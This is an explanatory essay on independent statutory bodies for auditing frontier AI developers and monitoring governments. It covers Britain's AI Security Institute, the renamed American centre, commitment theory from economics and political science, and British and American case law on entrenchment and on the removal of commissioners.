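# Independent statutory bodies that audit frontier AI developers and bind future governments

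## What are these bodies, and which ones exist for AI today?

An independent statutory body is an organisation that a legislature creates by law to do a public job with some independence from current ministers. Many safety regulators, electoral commissions and fiscal watchdogs take this form. Legislators and researchers have proposed similar bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) that would check the companies building the most capable systems, report on whether governments keep their AI safety promises, or do both. Britain and the United States have government institutes that test AI models, but neither institute has a statute of its own.

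A body is *statutory* when an act of the legislature establishes it. Only another act can abolish it, so a minister who dislikes its findings would have to win a vote to do so. A statutory body can still have very little *independence*. That depends on who appoints its head and who can dismiss them, who sets its budget and for how many years, whether its staff answer to the body or to a ministry, and whether it can publish its findings without asking permission. A regulator also needs some independence from industry. If it relies on the firms it oversees for information, money or its officials' next jobs, it may come to serve them, which economists call regulatory capture.

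A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though each law draws the boundary differently. An *audit* of such a company is an outside check of its safety claims and practices against a stated standard, by people with access to non-public information. The standard may include a risk threshold, a level of risk or capability above which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Audits differ from *evaluations*, which the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined as systematic assessments of a system's safety-relevant properties, with no pass or fail at the end. If an evaluation shows that a model can help with a cyberattack, an auditor also checks whether the company did what it had promised to do about it.

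### Checking companies and checking governments

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, which Parliament created through the Energy Act 2013, is a familiar example of a body that checks companies. Nobody may run a nuclear power station in Britain without its licence. Its inspectors can enter a site and demand documents, and it can order an operator to stop unsafe work.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, which Parliament put on a statutory footing in 2011, publishes the British government's official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. It also judges whether the government is on course to meet the fiscal targets that ministers set for themselves. The chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss its chair. The office cannot stop a budget. Its influence comes from publishing its findings, which show Parliament and investors in government debt when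 a chancellor is likely to miss a target. The Climate Change Committee does comparable work on Britain's emissions targets. The general term for this work is *government monitoring*, which means published, independent reporting on whether a government is meeting its own legal commitments.

Auditing companies and monitoring governments have different requirements. An auditor of companies needs the right to enter firms that want to keep information secret, staff who understand the technology, and some way to penalise firms that refuse. A monitor of governments needs fewer powers, but it does need a legal commitment to measure ministers against and a head whom they cannot easily sack. Success at one job is therefore weak evidence that a body would succeed at the other. A single body with both jobs would also face a conflict, since it would seek ministers' backing to enforce its demands on companies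 while publishing criticism of the same ministers.

### The AI Security Institute in Britain

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November, the government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute without an act of Parliament. It called the Institute "a new institution established for the long-term" and tasked it with evaluating advanced AI systems, doing basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government also said that the Institute "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one.

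Access to the models came from a promise by the leading companies, announced by Sunak, to give the Taskforce priority access to their systems. In the Institute's founding paper, the government undertook only to seek the same access for the Institute. The evidence so far suggests that the promise has been valuable. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that it has access to leading models before their release, and that working closely with the companies lets it see how they develop them. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, observed that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models all list multiple vulnerabilities that AISI had found. But AISI has no direct regulatory powers. A company that withdrew access would only be breaking its promise, and AISI would have no standard to hold it to.

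In February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous summer, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The founding paper had named societal impacts, including biased outputs, as one of four priorities for early evaluations. A different party had been in government when the organisation was founded fifteen months earlier, and Kyle did not need Parliament's agreement to change its name and emphasis.

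AISI remains a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its directors can address the head of government in public, as Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell did in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), but DSIT decides AISI's budget. In its research plans, DSIT (2025) set out £66 million for AISI in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. It described the figures as a guide and kept the freedom to move money away from work that was not delivering. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026) reported an additional £120 million for AISI in the October 2026 budget, but did not say what period the money covers. The planned cut of about 9 per cent and the later increase both came out of ordinary spending rounds, and another round could reverse the increase.

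### The American counterpart and its three names

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under an executive order of President Joe Biden, as Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* (2025) recounts. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Donald Trump revoked Biden's directives on AI in January 2025, in his first week back in office. The institute kept its name until 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

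Lutnick presented this as a change of purpose. Innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The new centre was to be industry's main government contact for testing. It would sign voluntary agreements with developers, evaluate demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, assess the systems of foreign adversaries, and guard American firms against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Much of this overlaps with AISI's work, especially on cyber and biological risk, but AISI never had the task of resisting other countries' rules.

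The body is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It took this name in the weeks after an executive order in late September 2026 directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), the order applies to official communications and other non-statutory documents, and for now the new term has the same meaning as the old one. The task list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is nearly identical to the 2025 list, with "SI" in place of "AI".

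None of the renamings gave the centre a firmer legal basis. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* (2026) reported in June that the centre "lacks a formal authorization from Congress". Legislators in both chambers have tried to provide one. Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026) reported that Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, revived a bill in February that would authorise the centre to develop voluntary standards. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which the committee advanced unanimously in June, would establish the centre by amending the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

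Congress gives the centre about $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026) reports that the centre received the same sum in each of the two previous fiscal years. Transformer puts AISI's budget at almost six times the centre's, largely because it counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which raises the centre's total for the year to about $15 million. The House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the centre probably needed closer to $100 million.

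### What the lack of a statute means in practice

A minister can rename, redirect or close a body of this kind without a vote. Nobody has closed either of them, but in 2026 the Trump administration took actions short of closure that affected nearly every arrangement on which independence depends.

In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started as the centre's director. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

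In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website on the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. However, NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and has issued guidance under the CAISSI name on handling incidents during training and evaluation. Even so, members of Congress began asking in August why the safety reports had stopped.

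In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three senior officials of the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry. Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, and a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Neither report documents an altered finding, but one would be hard to document while the assessments stay unpublished.

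No one in the federal government or at the companies was legally required to follow the centre's advice. When the administration put export controls on Mythos and Fable, Fall reportedly knew from a briefing what the technology could do, and the centre appears to have run its own tests a few days before the shutdown. According to Transformer, a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders settled the matter, and the centre's evaluations had little influence.

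A statute would have prevented some of this. Names are the simplest thing for a statute to protect. In September 2025, Trump could make "Department of War" only a secondary title for the Department of Defense, because an act of Congress sets the department's legal name. Protecting a director or the right to publish is harder and depends on what the act says.

AISI has had a far better year than the American centre on the same legal footing, which complicates the argument. It has more than three times as many staff. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Andy Burnham relied on AISI's judgement when he told a committee of MPs in November 2026 that AI capabilities could outrun human control. A body without a statute can therefore have great influence while the head of government wants its advice. That influence comes from closeness to power, which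 is what worries critics in Washington, and it may not survive a prime minister with other interests. Doing without an act also has advantages. The British government went from announcing a taskforce to opening a permanent institute in about seven months, and it left the institute free to change its activities as the technology moved. An act takes longer and has to fix definitions in a field where the UK government itself called the term "frontier AI" contested.

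Much depends on what the statute says. The House bill would mostly make the centre permanent. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that under the bill the centre could do something similar to its present work, "but maybe a little bit better". A statute would need further clauses to let a body demand models or documents from frontier developers. It would also need them to provide a check on government itself, which is in neither institute's remit. Legislators would have to write ministers' promises into the statute and require ministers to respond when an independent report finds that they have fallen short.

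## Why would a government tie its successors' hands?

A government that writes its promises into a statute gives up some of its own freedom as well as its successors'. Economists and political scientists have offered two main reasons it might do so. It may need firms and citizens to believe that a policy will last, or it may expect to lose office and want the policy to survive.

### Time inconsistency and central banks

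Time inconsistency arises when the best long-run policy stops being the best choice for whoever holds power later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build. The government announces that it will not pay for dams and levees, but builders can see that it will want to protect people once they live there. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided that expense.

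The government in this example faces a problem of timing. People act on what they expect it to do, and by the time it decides, it can't change what they have done. Kydland and Prescott stressed that this problem does not come from short-sightedness, since the policymaker weighs the whole future effect of each decision.

Kydland and Prescott applied their argument mainly to inflation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), published when the two men won the Nobel prize in economics, sets out a standard version of the model. Unemployment is u = u* − α(π − πᵉ), where u* is its equilibrium rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed wages, and α is a positive number. The policymaker dislikes inflation, with weight γ, but also wants unemployment to be ku*, where k is less than 1.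 Once wages are fixed, surprise inflation makes labour cheaper, so firms hire more. Workers foresee this temptation and ask for higher wages in advance. Inflation ends up at α(1 − k)u*/γ, while unemployment stays at u*. If people had believed a promise of zero inflation, the country would have had the same unemployment and no inflation.

Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that everyone could see when a policymaker broke one, and procedures that made the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that new monetary and fiscal rules might take effect only after a two-year delay. But simple rules work badly when there are shocks that nobody foresaw. In 1985 the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to an independent central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. In the formula, a banker with twice the γ produces half the inflation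 and can still respond to a recession. From the early 1990s many countries made their central banks more independent, and the Academy says this line of research had a large influence on the reforms in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the argument to regulators in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998). He thought the main reason governments now delegate power to independent bodies was probably the need for credible commitments, which are commitments that others have good reason to expect the government to keep. For example, once a water company has laid its pipes, it cannot take them elsewhere, so politicians can hold its prices below cost. A company that foresees this will not lay the pipes. Nearly thirty American states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, and some economic historians think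 they did so to stop cities from treating utilities this way.

Majone also described a simpler problem, which he called short-termism. Politicians face regular elections, so they have little incentive to pursue policies that would succeed, if at all, only after the next election. This problem arises from elections, whereas Kydland and Prescott's policymaker would break promises even without them.

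### Insulating a policy from the other side

The second explanation, political uncertainty, comes largely from the American political scientist Terry Moe. A group that wins power can design an agency as it likes but "does not own what it creates" (Moe, quoted in de Figueiredo 2001, *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*). Its opponents may win the next election and inherit the agency, so the group protects its policy while it can. It writes a detailed mandate, hires professionals who will defend their own autonomy, limits political oversight and gives the courts a larger role. Moe thought that these protections often made agencies worse at their jobs, and that their creators accepted this to make their policies last. The American AI Safety Institute, which rested on an executive order, had no such protection.

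British telecoms regulation is a clearer case of insulation. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi 2005) quotes Steven Vogel's account, in which the Thatcher government's leaders wanted independent regulators that a Labour government could not easily capture. Political appointees in American departments seem to have the same motive. *Strategic Subdelegation*, by Feinstein and Nou, found that they are especially likely to hand authority to like-minded civil servants in the last months before the other party takes over.

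A party that binds its opponents also binds itself if it returns to power. Gilardi concludes that a party gains most from insulation when it expects to lose office and stay out for a long time. De Figueiredo's model likewise predicts that, where one side usually wins, only the weaker side will insulate its programmes. In the same model, if two parties expect to alternate in power and both gain enough from stability, each may leave the other's programmes alone so that its own receive the same treatment. Parties can also strike a deal before an election, though Strausz (2010) argues that they then need a regulator with some political independence to carry it out.

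The two motives favor different people to run the body. A coalition protecting its policy wants an ally in charge, while a government seeking credibility may do better with someone stricter than itself, as Rogoff proposed. Appointing someone stricter goes against what Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, calls the "ally principle", the usual expectation that people delegate to those who share their goals.

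Gilardi's 2005 study of 106 regulators in seventeen European countries found some support for both explanations. He scored each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 1, using rules on matters such as dismissal, budgets and powers. Utility regulators, which have investors to reassure, scored about twice as high on average as regulators of medicines, food safety and the environment. Regulators also tended to be more independent where governments with different preferences often replaced one another. The scores measure how governments designed the bodies, so they are weak evidence that the designs worked. In the United States, 62 per cent of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and Lewis, in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), names political turnover as a primary cause.

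### What breach and repeal have to cost

An invented example shows what a statute has to achieve. Suppose a law requires audits of frontier developers, and a new government is thinking of relaxing them. Doing so would bring the government 5 units of benefit during its term, in investment and political support. It would also cause society 10 units of expected harm, only 2 of which would fall within that term. Even if all 5 units of benefit went to society, it would be 5 worse off overall. But a government that considered only its own term would see a net gain of 3.

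It can collect that gain by openly breaking the law or by repealing it. Breaking the law loses it c through criticism, court cases and lost votes, while repeal loses it r in parliamentary time and political effort. It will choose the option with the smaller loss if that loss is less than 3, so it complies only when both c and r exceed 3.

| Cost of breach (c) | Cost of repeal (r) | What the government does | What it gains |
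|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Breaks the law | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | Repeals the law | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | Keeps the audits | 0 |

Monitoring the government raises c. A breach that nobody notices does the government almost no harm, but an independent report to Parliament makes the breach public. In the table, a monitor that raises c from 1 to 4 moves the government from the first row to the second, so the government repeals the law instead of ignoring it. The audits end either way. The monitor makes the decision more open, which has some value, but it does not bind the government.

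Economists found the same weakness in central bank independence. Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only moves the commitment problem, because a government tempted to break its promise on inflation will also be tempted to take back the bank's independence. In the model in *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (Perino, 2008), McCallum is right when the best policy is fixed in advance, but delegation improves credibility when policy has to respond to events. A government that cannot specify every future decision can still make a lasting choice about who will decide. *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies* (Gilardi, 2002) quotes Peter Moser's point that the benefits of independence "depend on the existence of some costs of withdrawing the independence".

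The difficulty of repeal varies with the political system. An American law is hard to pass because so many people can block it, and the same people can block its repeal. Moe and Michael Caldwell argued that a statute gives much less protection in a parliamentary system, where a government with a majority can repeal an act almost as easily as its predecessor passed it. Yet Gilardi's 2005 study found that regulators tended to be more independent in countries where fewer parties or institutions could block a change of policy. He reads this as governments using independent bodies to supply stability that their constitutions do not, which leaves open how well those bodies supply it. If r in Britain is to exceed 3, the difficulty will probably have to come from politics, for instance from voters or opposition parties who would punish a repeal.

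### Where AI fits the theory

Kydland, Prescott, Majone and Gilardi built and tested these ideas on inflation, utilities and other older policy fields. Applying them to AI is an inference based on the structure of the problem, not on studies of AI policy.

The benefits of relaxing audits, such as faster product launches and more investment, would arrive quickly and have obvious beneficiaries. The harm might come years later or not at all, and even a serious accident might be hard to trace to a particular minister's decision. This is the short-termism Majone describes, and the worked example above has the same form.

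AI may also have a flood-plain problem. A developer deciding whether to hire safety staff or build more secure facilities has to guess whether the audits will still be strict when the work is finished. If it expects ministers to give way, it will spend less. Few companies can then pass when the audits begin, and ministers do give way because failing all the others would be very expensive. Something similar could happen if hospitals and banks came to depend on a model before anyone had audited it. In these cases, a statute that companies expected ministers to enforce would change their behaviour before the audits began.

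Rivalry between states makes commitment harder. If ministers fear that another country is about to overtake theirs, the gain from relaxing audits might rise from 5 to 8, and c and r would then both have to exceed 6. A statute that was strong enough when rivalry was low could then fail. Majone described a related difficulty in European environmental policy, where national regulators had reason to go easy on polluters at home. Member states made strict rules more credible by giving powers to the European Commission. The United States and China have no such body above them. Each country's auditor could still give the rival government some evidence of what the companies it audits were doing, if that government trusted the auditor.

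### Where it fits badly

Serious harm from AI could come within a single term of office. If 6 of the 10 units of harm fell in the government's own term, relaxing the audits would leave it 1 unit worse off on balance, so it would keep them even without a statute. People who expect dangerous systems very soon therefore have less reason to worry about short-termism. But this holds only if the government believes the estimate. Ministers who think the danger is exaggerated will treat harm expected next year much as they treat harm expected in twenty years.

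A bigger difficulty is disagreement about the right policy. Central banks received a goal, usually stable prices, that most people accepted and statisticians could measure. Experts on AI disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, which models need an audit and what would count as passing. A law that binds future governments could therefore hold them to a mistaken policy. Alesina and Tabellini (2003), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, conclude that elected politicians tend to be the better choice when nobody knows in advance what the public will want. *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government* (2008) finds, in a model of time inconsistency, that a government unsure of the best policy may do better to choose an adviser carefully and keep the decision for itself. Both results favour a statute that fixes the duty to undergo audits and to answer published reports,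 but leaves the technical standard easier to revise.

AI audits also lack the supporters that helped independent regulators elsewhere. Investors in a power station want a regulator that politicians cannot control, because they fear that politicians will take their profits. A frontier developer's investors, however, may gain when politicians relax the rules. Gilardi found low independence scores for food, medicines and environmental regulators, which suggests that governments feel less pressure to grant independence when the aim is to protect the public.

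### The democratic objection

Critics can fairly ask what right a current majority has to bind future ones. Voters ten years from now will know more about AI than anyone does today, and they will be subject to the policy.

How well a government can justify binding its successors depends on its motive. Kydland and Prescott imagined workers who control the government and choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. Capitalists then save more, and wages rise. A majority that limits itself like this does so for its own benefit, but a coalition that insulates its policy because it expects to lose needs a better justification, since it is trying to frustrate the voters who will defeat it.

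Another objection is that independent bodies give power to people nobody elected. John Locke wrote that the legislature "cannot transfer the power of making laws to any other hands". In 1955 Marver Bernstein called the independence of American regulatory commissions "a serious danger to the growth of political democracy". Majone, who quotes both, replied that legislatures write these bodies' mandates and supervise their work, and that the bodies must give reasons for their decisions, which courts can review. He admitted that politicians can transfer powers but not their own legitimacy. He also found in 1998 that Britain's utility regulators faced little organised supervision from Parliament and weak review by the courts. The objection matters more for an auditor that could stop a company from releasing a model than for a monitor that reports on ministers, because the monitor takes no decision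 away from elected politicians and its reports help voters judge them.

The usual reply to the charge of binding future majorities is that voters keep the last word as long as the legislature can repeal the delegation. A later government can end AI audits by passing an act in public and answering for it at the next election. This reply is persuasive only while a determined majority can still repeal the law, but the worked example requires repeal to be difficult. Anyone designing such a statute has to decide what should make it difficult. If r is high because voters would punish the government for repeal, the statute holds ministers to what the public wants. But if the difficulty comes from requiring a two-thirds majority, where a constitution allows that, a minority can preserve a policy that most voters have rejected. Kydland and Prescott's two-year delay is a compromise, because the new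 majority eventually gets its way but the public and the companies have time to respond before the audits stop.

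## Can a law bind a later government?

A statute can bind a later government, meaning the ministers or the president who run the state from day to day, because they must obey the law until the legislature changes it. Binding a later legislature is much harder, since changing the law is its job. A two-thirds rule or a two-year delay would protect AI audits only if the next legislature could not repeal it, and in Britain and the United States it almost certainly could.

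British judges have enforced this duty against ministers several times. In 1993 the home secretary, Michael Howard, announced a less generous scheme for compensating victims of violent crime than the one Parliament had passed in 1988. The House of Lords ruled in 1995 that he could not use his own powers to defeat the statute. In 2017 the Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice that Britain was leaving the European Union. In both cases Parliament then passed the legislation ministers wanted within the year, so such a ruling may only delay a government with a secure majority.

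In the compensation case, the 1988 act let the home secretary choose when the scheme would start. He never chose a date, and the judges would not order him to. If an AI statute let ministers decide when audits start, they could likewise block the audits by never setting a date.

### Parliamentary sovereignty

Under *parliamentary sovereignty*, the main doctrine of the British constitution, Parliament can make or repeal any law, and no Parliament can bind a later one. If two acts conflict, judges apply the later one, even if it never mentions the earlier. Lawyers call this *implied repeal*. According to *A Tale of Two Supremacies, Four Greengrocers, A Fishmonger* (2003), generations of British lawyers learned to compare statutes only by their dates. Parliament tried to escape this rule in a 1919 act on compensation for land, which provided that inconsistent terms in other acts would have no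 effect. The Court of Appeal held in 1934 that a 1925 housing act still prevailed over it.

*Entrenchment* means making a law harder to repeal than an ordinary law, and some lawyers think Parliament can do it indirectly. Under their *manner and form* theory, a Parliament cannot limit what laws its successors pass, but it can change the procedure for passing them. So if an act required a two-thirds vote to end AI audits, a repeal passed by a simple majority would not be a valid act, and judges would ignore it.

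The leading case, *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932), began with an attempt to stop the Labor party from abolishing the state's upper house. In 1929 a conservative government passed a law requiring a referendum to abolish the house or to repeal the referendum requirement itself. Labor won the next election, and both houses passed bills to repeal the requirement and abolish the upper house without a referendum. The Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from the empire, held that the bills could not become law unless voters approved them, and the upper house still exists.

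This is the kind of insulation that Terry Moe described, and it worked. But the judges relied on an 1865 act in which the Westminster Parliament told colonial legislatures to follow whatever "manner and form" their own laws required, and no higher legislature has ever told Westminster to do the same.

British judges came closest to endorsing the theory in a case about fox-hunting. The Commons had passed the Hunting Act 2004 without the Lords' consent, under the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949. Hunt supporters argued that the 1949 act was invalid because the Lords had not consented to that either. In *Jackson and others v. Her Majesty's Attorney General* (2005), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the challenge, and some of the judges also commented on questions they did not need to decide. Lord Steyn thought that Parliament could require a two-thirds majority in both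 houses for a particular purpose, and that nobody could then disregard the requirement. Baroness Hale reasoned that if Parliament could make legislating easier for itself, it might also be able to make it harder, but she did not decide the point.

*Revisiting the 'Manner and Form' Theory of Parliamentary Sovereignty* argues that a majority of the judges in the hunting case accepted the theory, openly or by implication, and that British courts should find cases like Trethowan persuasive. The argument relies heavily on remarks that did not decide the case. A judge who accepts a procedure for bypassing the Lords, which gives the elected chamber more power, also need not accept a two-thirds rule, which takes power away from that chamber. No British court has refused to apply an act because too few MPs voted for it.

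A more modest protection comes from *Thoburn v Sunderland City Council* (2002). Five traders argued that a 1985 act allowing imperial measures had impliedly repealed part of the European Communities Act 1972, which ministers had used to impose metric ones. The Queen's Bench Division of the High Court rejected the argument. Lord Justice Laws added that some acts are *constitutional statutes*, which Parliament can repeal only by making its intention explicit. His examples included Magna Carta, the Human Rights Act 1998 and the 1972 act.

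However, Parliament can easily use explicit words. It repealed the 1972 act in 2018 by an ordinary majority. In 2023 a group of unionists invoked Thoburn to argue that new trade rules for Northern Ireland were unlawful because they conflicted with the Acts of Union of 1800. The legal commentator Green (2023) describes the Supreme Court as unimpressed by this argument. The judges held that Parliament had expressed itself clearly enough in the later legislation, whatever the status of the earlier acts.

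An AI audit act would probably not count as a constitutional statute. Lord Justice Laws described these as acts that shape the general relationship between citizens and the state, or that widen or narrow fundamental rights, and audits of a few companies do neither. Even if a court did give the act this status, ministers could still end the audits, but they would have to do so openly rather than in the small print of another bill.

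### The Fixed-term Parliaments Act

Britain tried a two-thirds rule for early elections in the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, which took away the prime minister's power to call an election at a convenient moment. The Liberal Democrats had just formed a coalition with the larger Conservative Party and did not want it to end the coalition as soon as the polls looked good. Under the act, an early election required either a vote of no confidence, followed by two weeks in which no new government won the confidence of the Commons, or a motion supported by two-thirds of all MPs (434 of 650).

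The rule did bind a government. Theresa May met its threshold easily in 2017, by 522 votes to 13, because the opposition wanted an election too. Boris Johnson, who had no majority, asked for an election three times in September and October 2019. More MPs voted for each motion than against it, but each fell far short of the 434 votes needed, so for eight weeks he could not call the election he wanted.

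The 2011 act did not bind the legislature. The day after his third defeat, Johnson introduced a short bill that set 12 December as the date of an election. The two-thirds rule did not apply to a bill, which needs only a majority of those voting. The Commons passed it that evening by 438 to 20. This was more than two-thirds of MPs, but 230 votes to 228 would have been enough. In 2022, when Johnson had a large majority, Parliament repealed the act and gave the prime minister the old power back.

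This history counts against relying on a two-thirds rule in an AI law, although it doesn't settle the manner and form debate. The 2011 act required a two-thirds vote for a motion but set no threshold for passing another act. Nobody knows how the courts would have treated a clause that also protected itself from repeal, as the one in New South Wales did. Politics weakened the act as much as its drafting did. By the 2019 election both main parties had promised repeal, so Johnson faced almost no political penalty for it, which means r in the worked example above was close to zero.

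### Why one Congress cannot bind the next

American courts have reached the same rule from a written constitution. In 1996, in *United States v. Winstar*, the Supreme Court repeated the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that one legislature may not bind its successors. The Court had applied the same principle in 1879, when it let Ohio legislators move a county seat from the town of Canfield, even though an earlier state law had "permanently established" it there.

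*Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) proposed abandoning the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. In its example, a statute contains a policy P, which bans bicycles from the park, and a rule R, which allows repeal of P only by a two-thirds majority. A later simple majority could repeal R first and then P. A further rule protecting R would itself need protection, and so on without end. The paper's solution is a rule R* that requires a two-thirds majority to repeal either P or R* itself. The New South Wales legislature had already passed a self-protecting rule of this kind in 1929.

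Posner and Vermeule also considered evasion. A hostile majority could leave the ban in place but tell the park police to concentrate on litter, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". They thought this no worse than the loopholes judges deal with every day in tax law. Evasion looks more serious for AI audits. A later Congress could keep the duty to undergo audits but redefine "frontier developer" so that no company qualified. Because the field moves so fast, a court would struggle to tell which changes were honest updates.

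Posner and Vermeule's positive case for entrenchment resembles Kydland and Prescott's. A government that can bind itself can borrow more cheaply, because lenders know that its successors will find it hard to default. Politicians can also bind one another. Members of Congress agreed that some military bases had to close, but each expected to give in to local pressure, so they handed the choice to an independent commission. Posner and Vermeule call this a "weak form" of entrenchment, since a simple majority could still have repealed the scheme. Under the base-closing law, the commission's whole list took effect unless Congress passed a resolution against it. An AI statute could apply the same rule to a commission's audit standards, which would then take effect even if Congress were too divided or distracted to act.

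Critics reply that the Constitution already contains a procedure for binding later Congresses. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport, who had made this argument in 1995. They argue that a statute that stopped a later Congress from acting would work just like a constitutional amendment, which Article V allows only with the support of two-thirds of both houses and three-quarters of the states. McGinnis and Rappaport later objected that Posner and Vermeule's proposal would be unfair, because 51 per cent of legislators could pass a law that only 67 per cent could repeal. *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (Roberts and Chemerinsky, 2003) is also a direct reply to Posner and Vermeule.

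The critics have the stronger argument, at least for AI. While the right audit standard is still in dispute, a narrow majority in one Congress has no special claim to settle it for the next ten Congresses. The proposal would also achieve less than it seems to. Posner and Vermeule took no position on whether judges should enforce an entrenched statute, and without judicial enforcement, a later Congress that ignored the two-thirds rule would face only criticism.

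Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish formal entrenchment, where a legal rule makes change harder, from functional entrenchment, which has a similar effect by other means, such as delegation to agencies and international bodies. They find it hard to justify policing formal entrenchment while allowing functional entrenchment. Courts do allow functional entrenchment, though, so designers of a long-lasting AI body are freer to use it than the formal kind. In the United States, the usual method was an independent commission whose members the president could not dismiss.

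### The president's power to remove commissioners

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, was the model for such bodies. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member, over policy. Humphrey died before his claim for lost pay was settled, and his estate pursued it. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled against Roosevelt. It reasoned that the FTC's work was mostly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial", so its members did not exercise the president's power. Congress then created many more independent agencies.

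In March 2025, Donald Trump did as Roosevelt had done and dismissed FTC commissioners. He removed the agency's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three that he was entitled to dismiss them, and overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

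Chief Justice John Roberts began from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one president. He wrote that officials who use that power are the president's assistants, and that the president can answer to voters for their work only if he can remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court for penalties that can run into billions of dollars. Roberts classed all of this as executive. He rejected the "quasi" categories, reasoning that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties.

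Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, pointing out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The Spokesman-Review's *Supreme Court expands presidential power by allowing firing of trade commissioner* (2026) reported that officials at more than two dozen other agencies have similar protection. The Court decided only the FTC's case, but most of those protections now look unsafe.

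The governors of the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, kept their protection from dismissal without cause on the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which he presented as the "cause" that the law required. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court ruled by five votes to four that he had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond, and that the protection itself was constitutional. Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, relied on history, noting that the founders had kept the First and Second Banks of the United States out of presidential control because they feared political manipulation of money. He described the Continental Congress as having to "tie its own hands" over the currency, which is an eighteenth-century version of the time-inconsistency argument.

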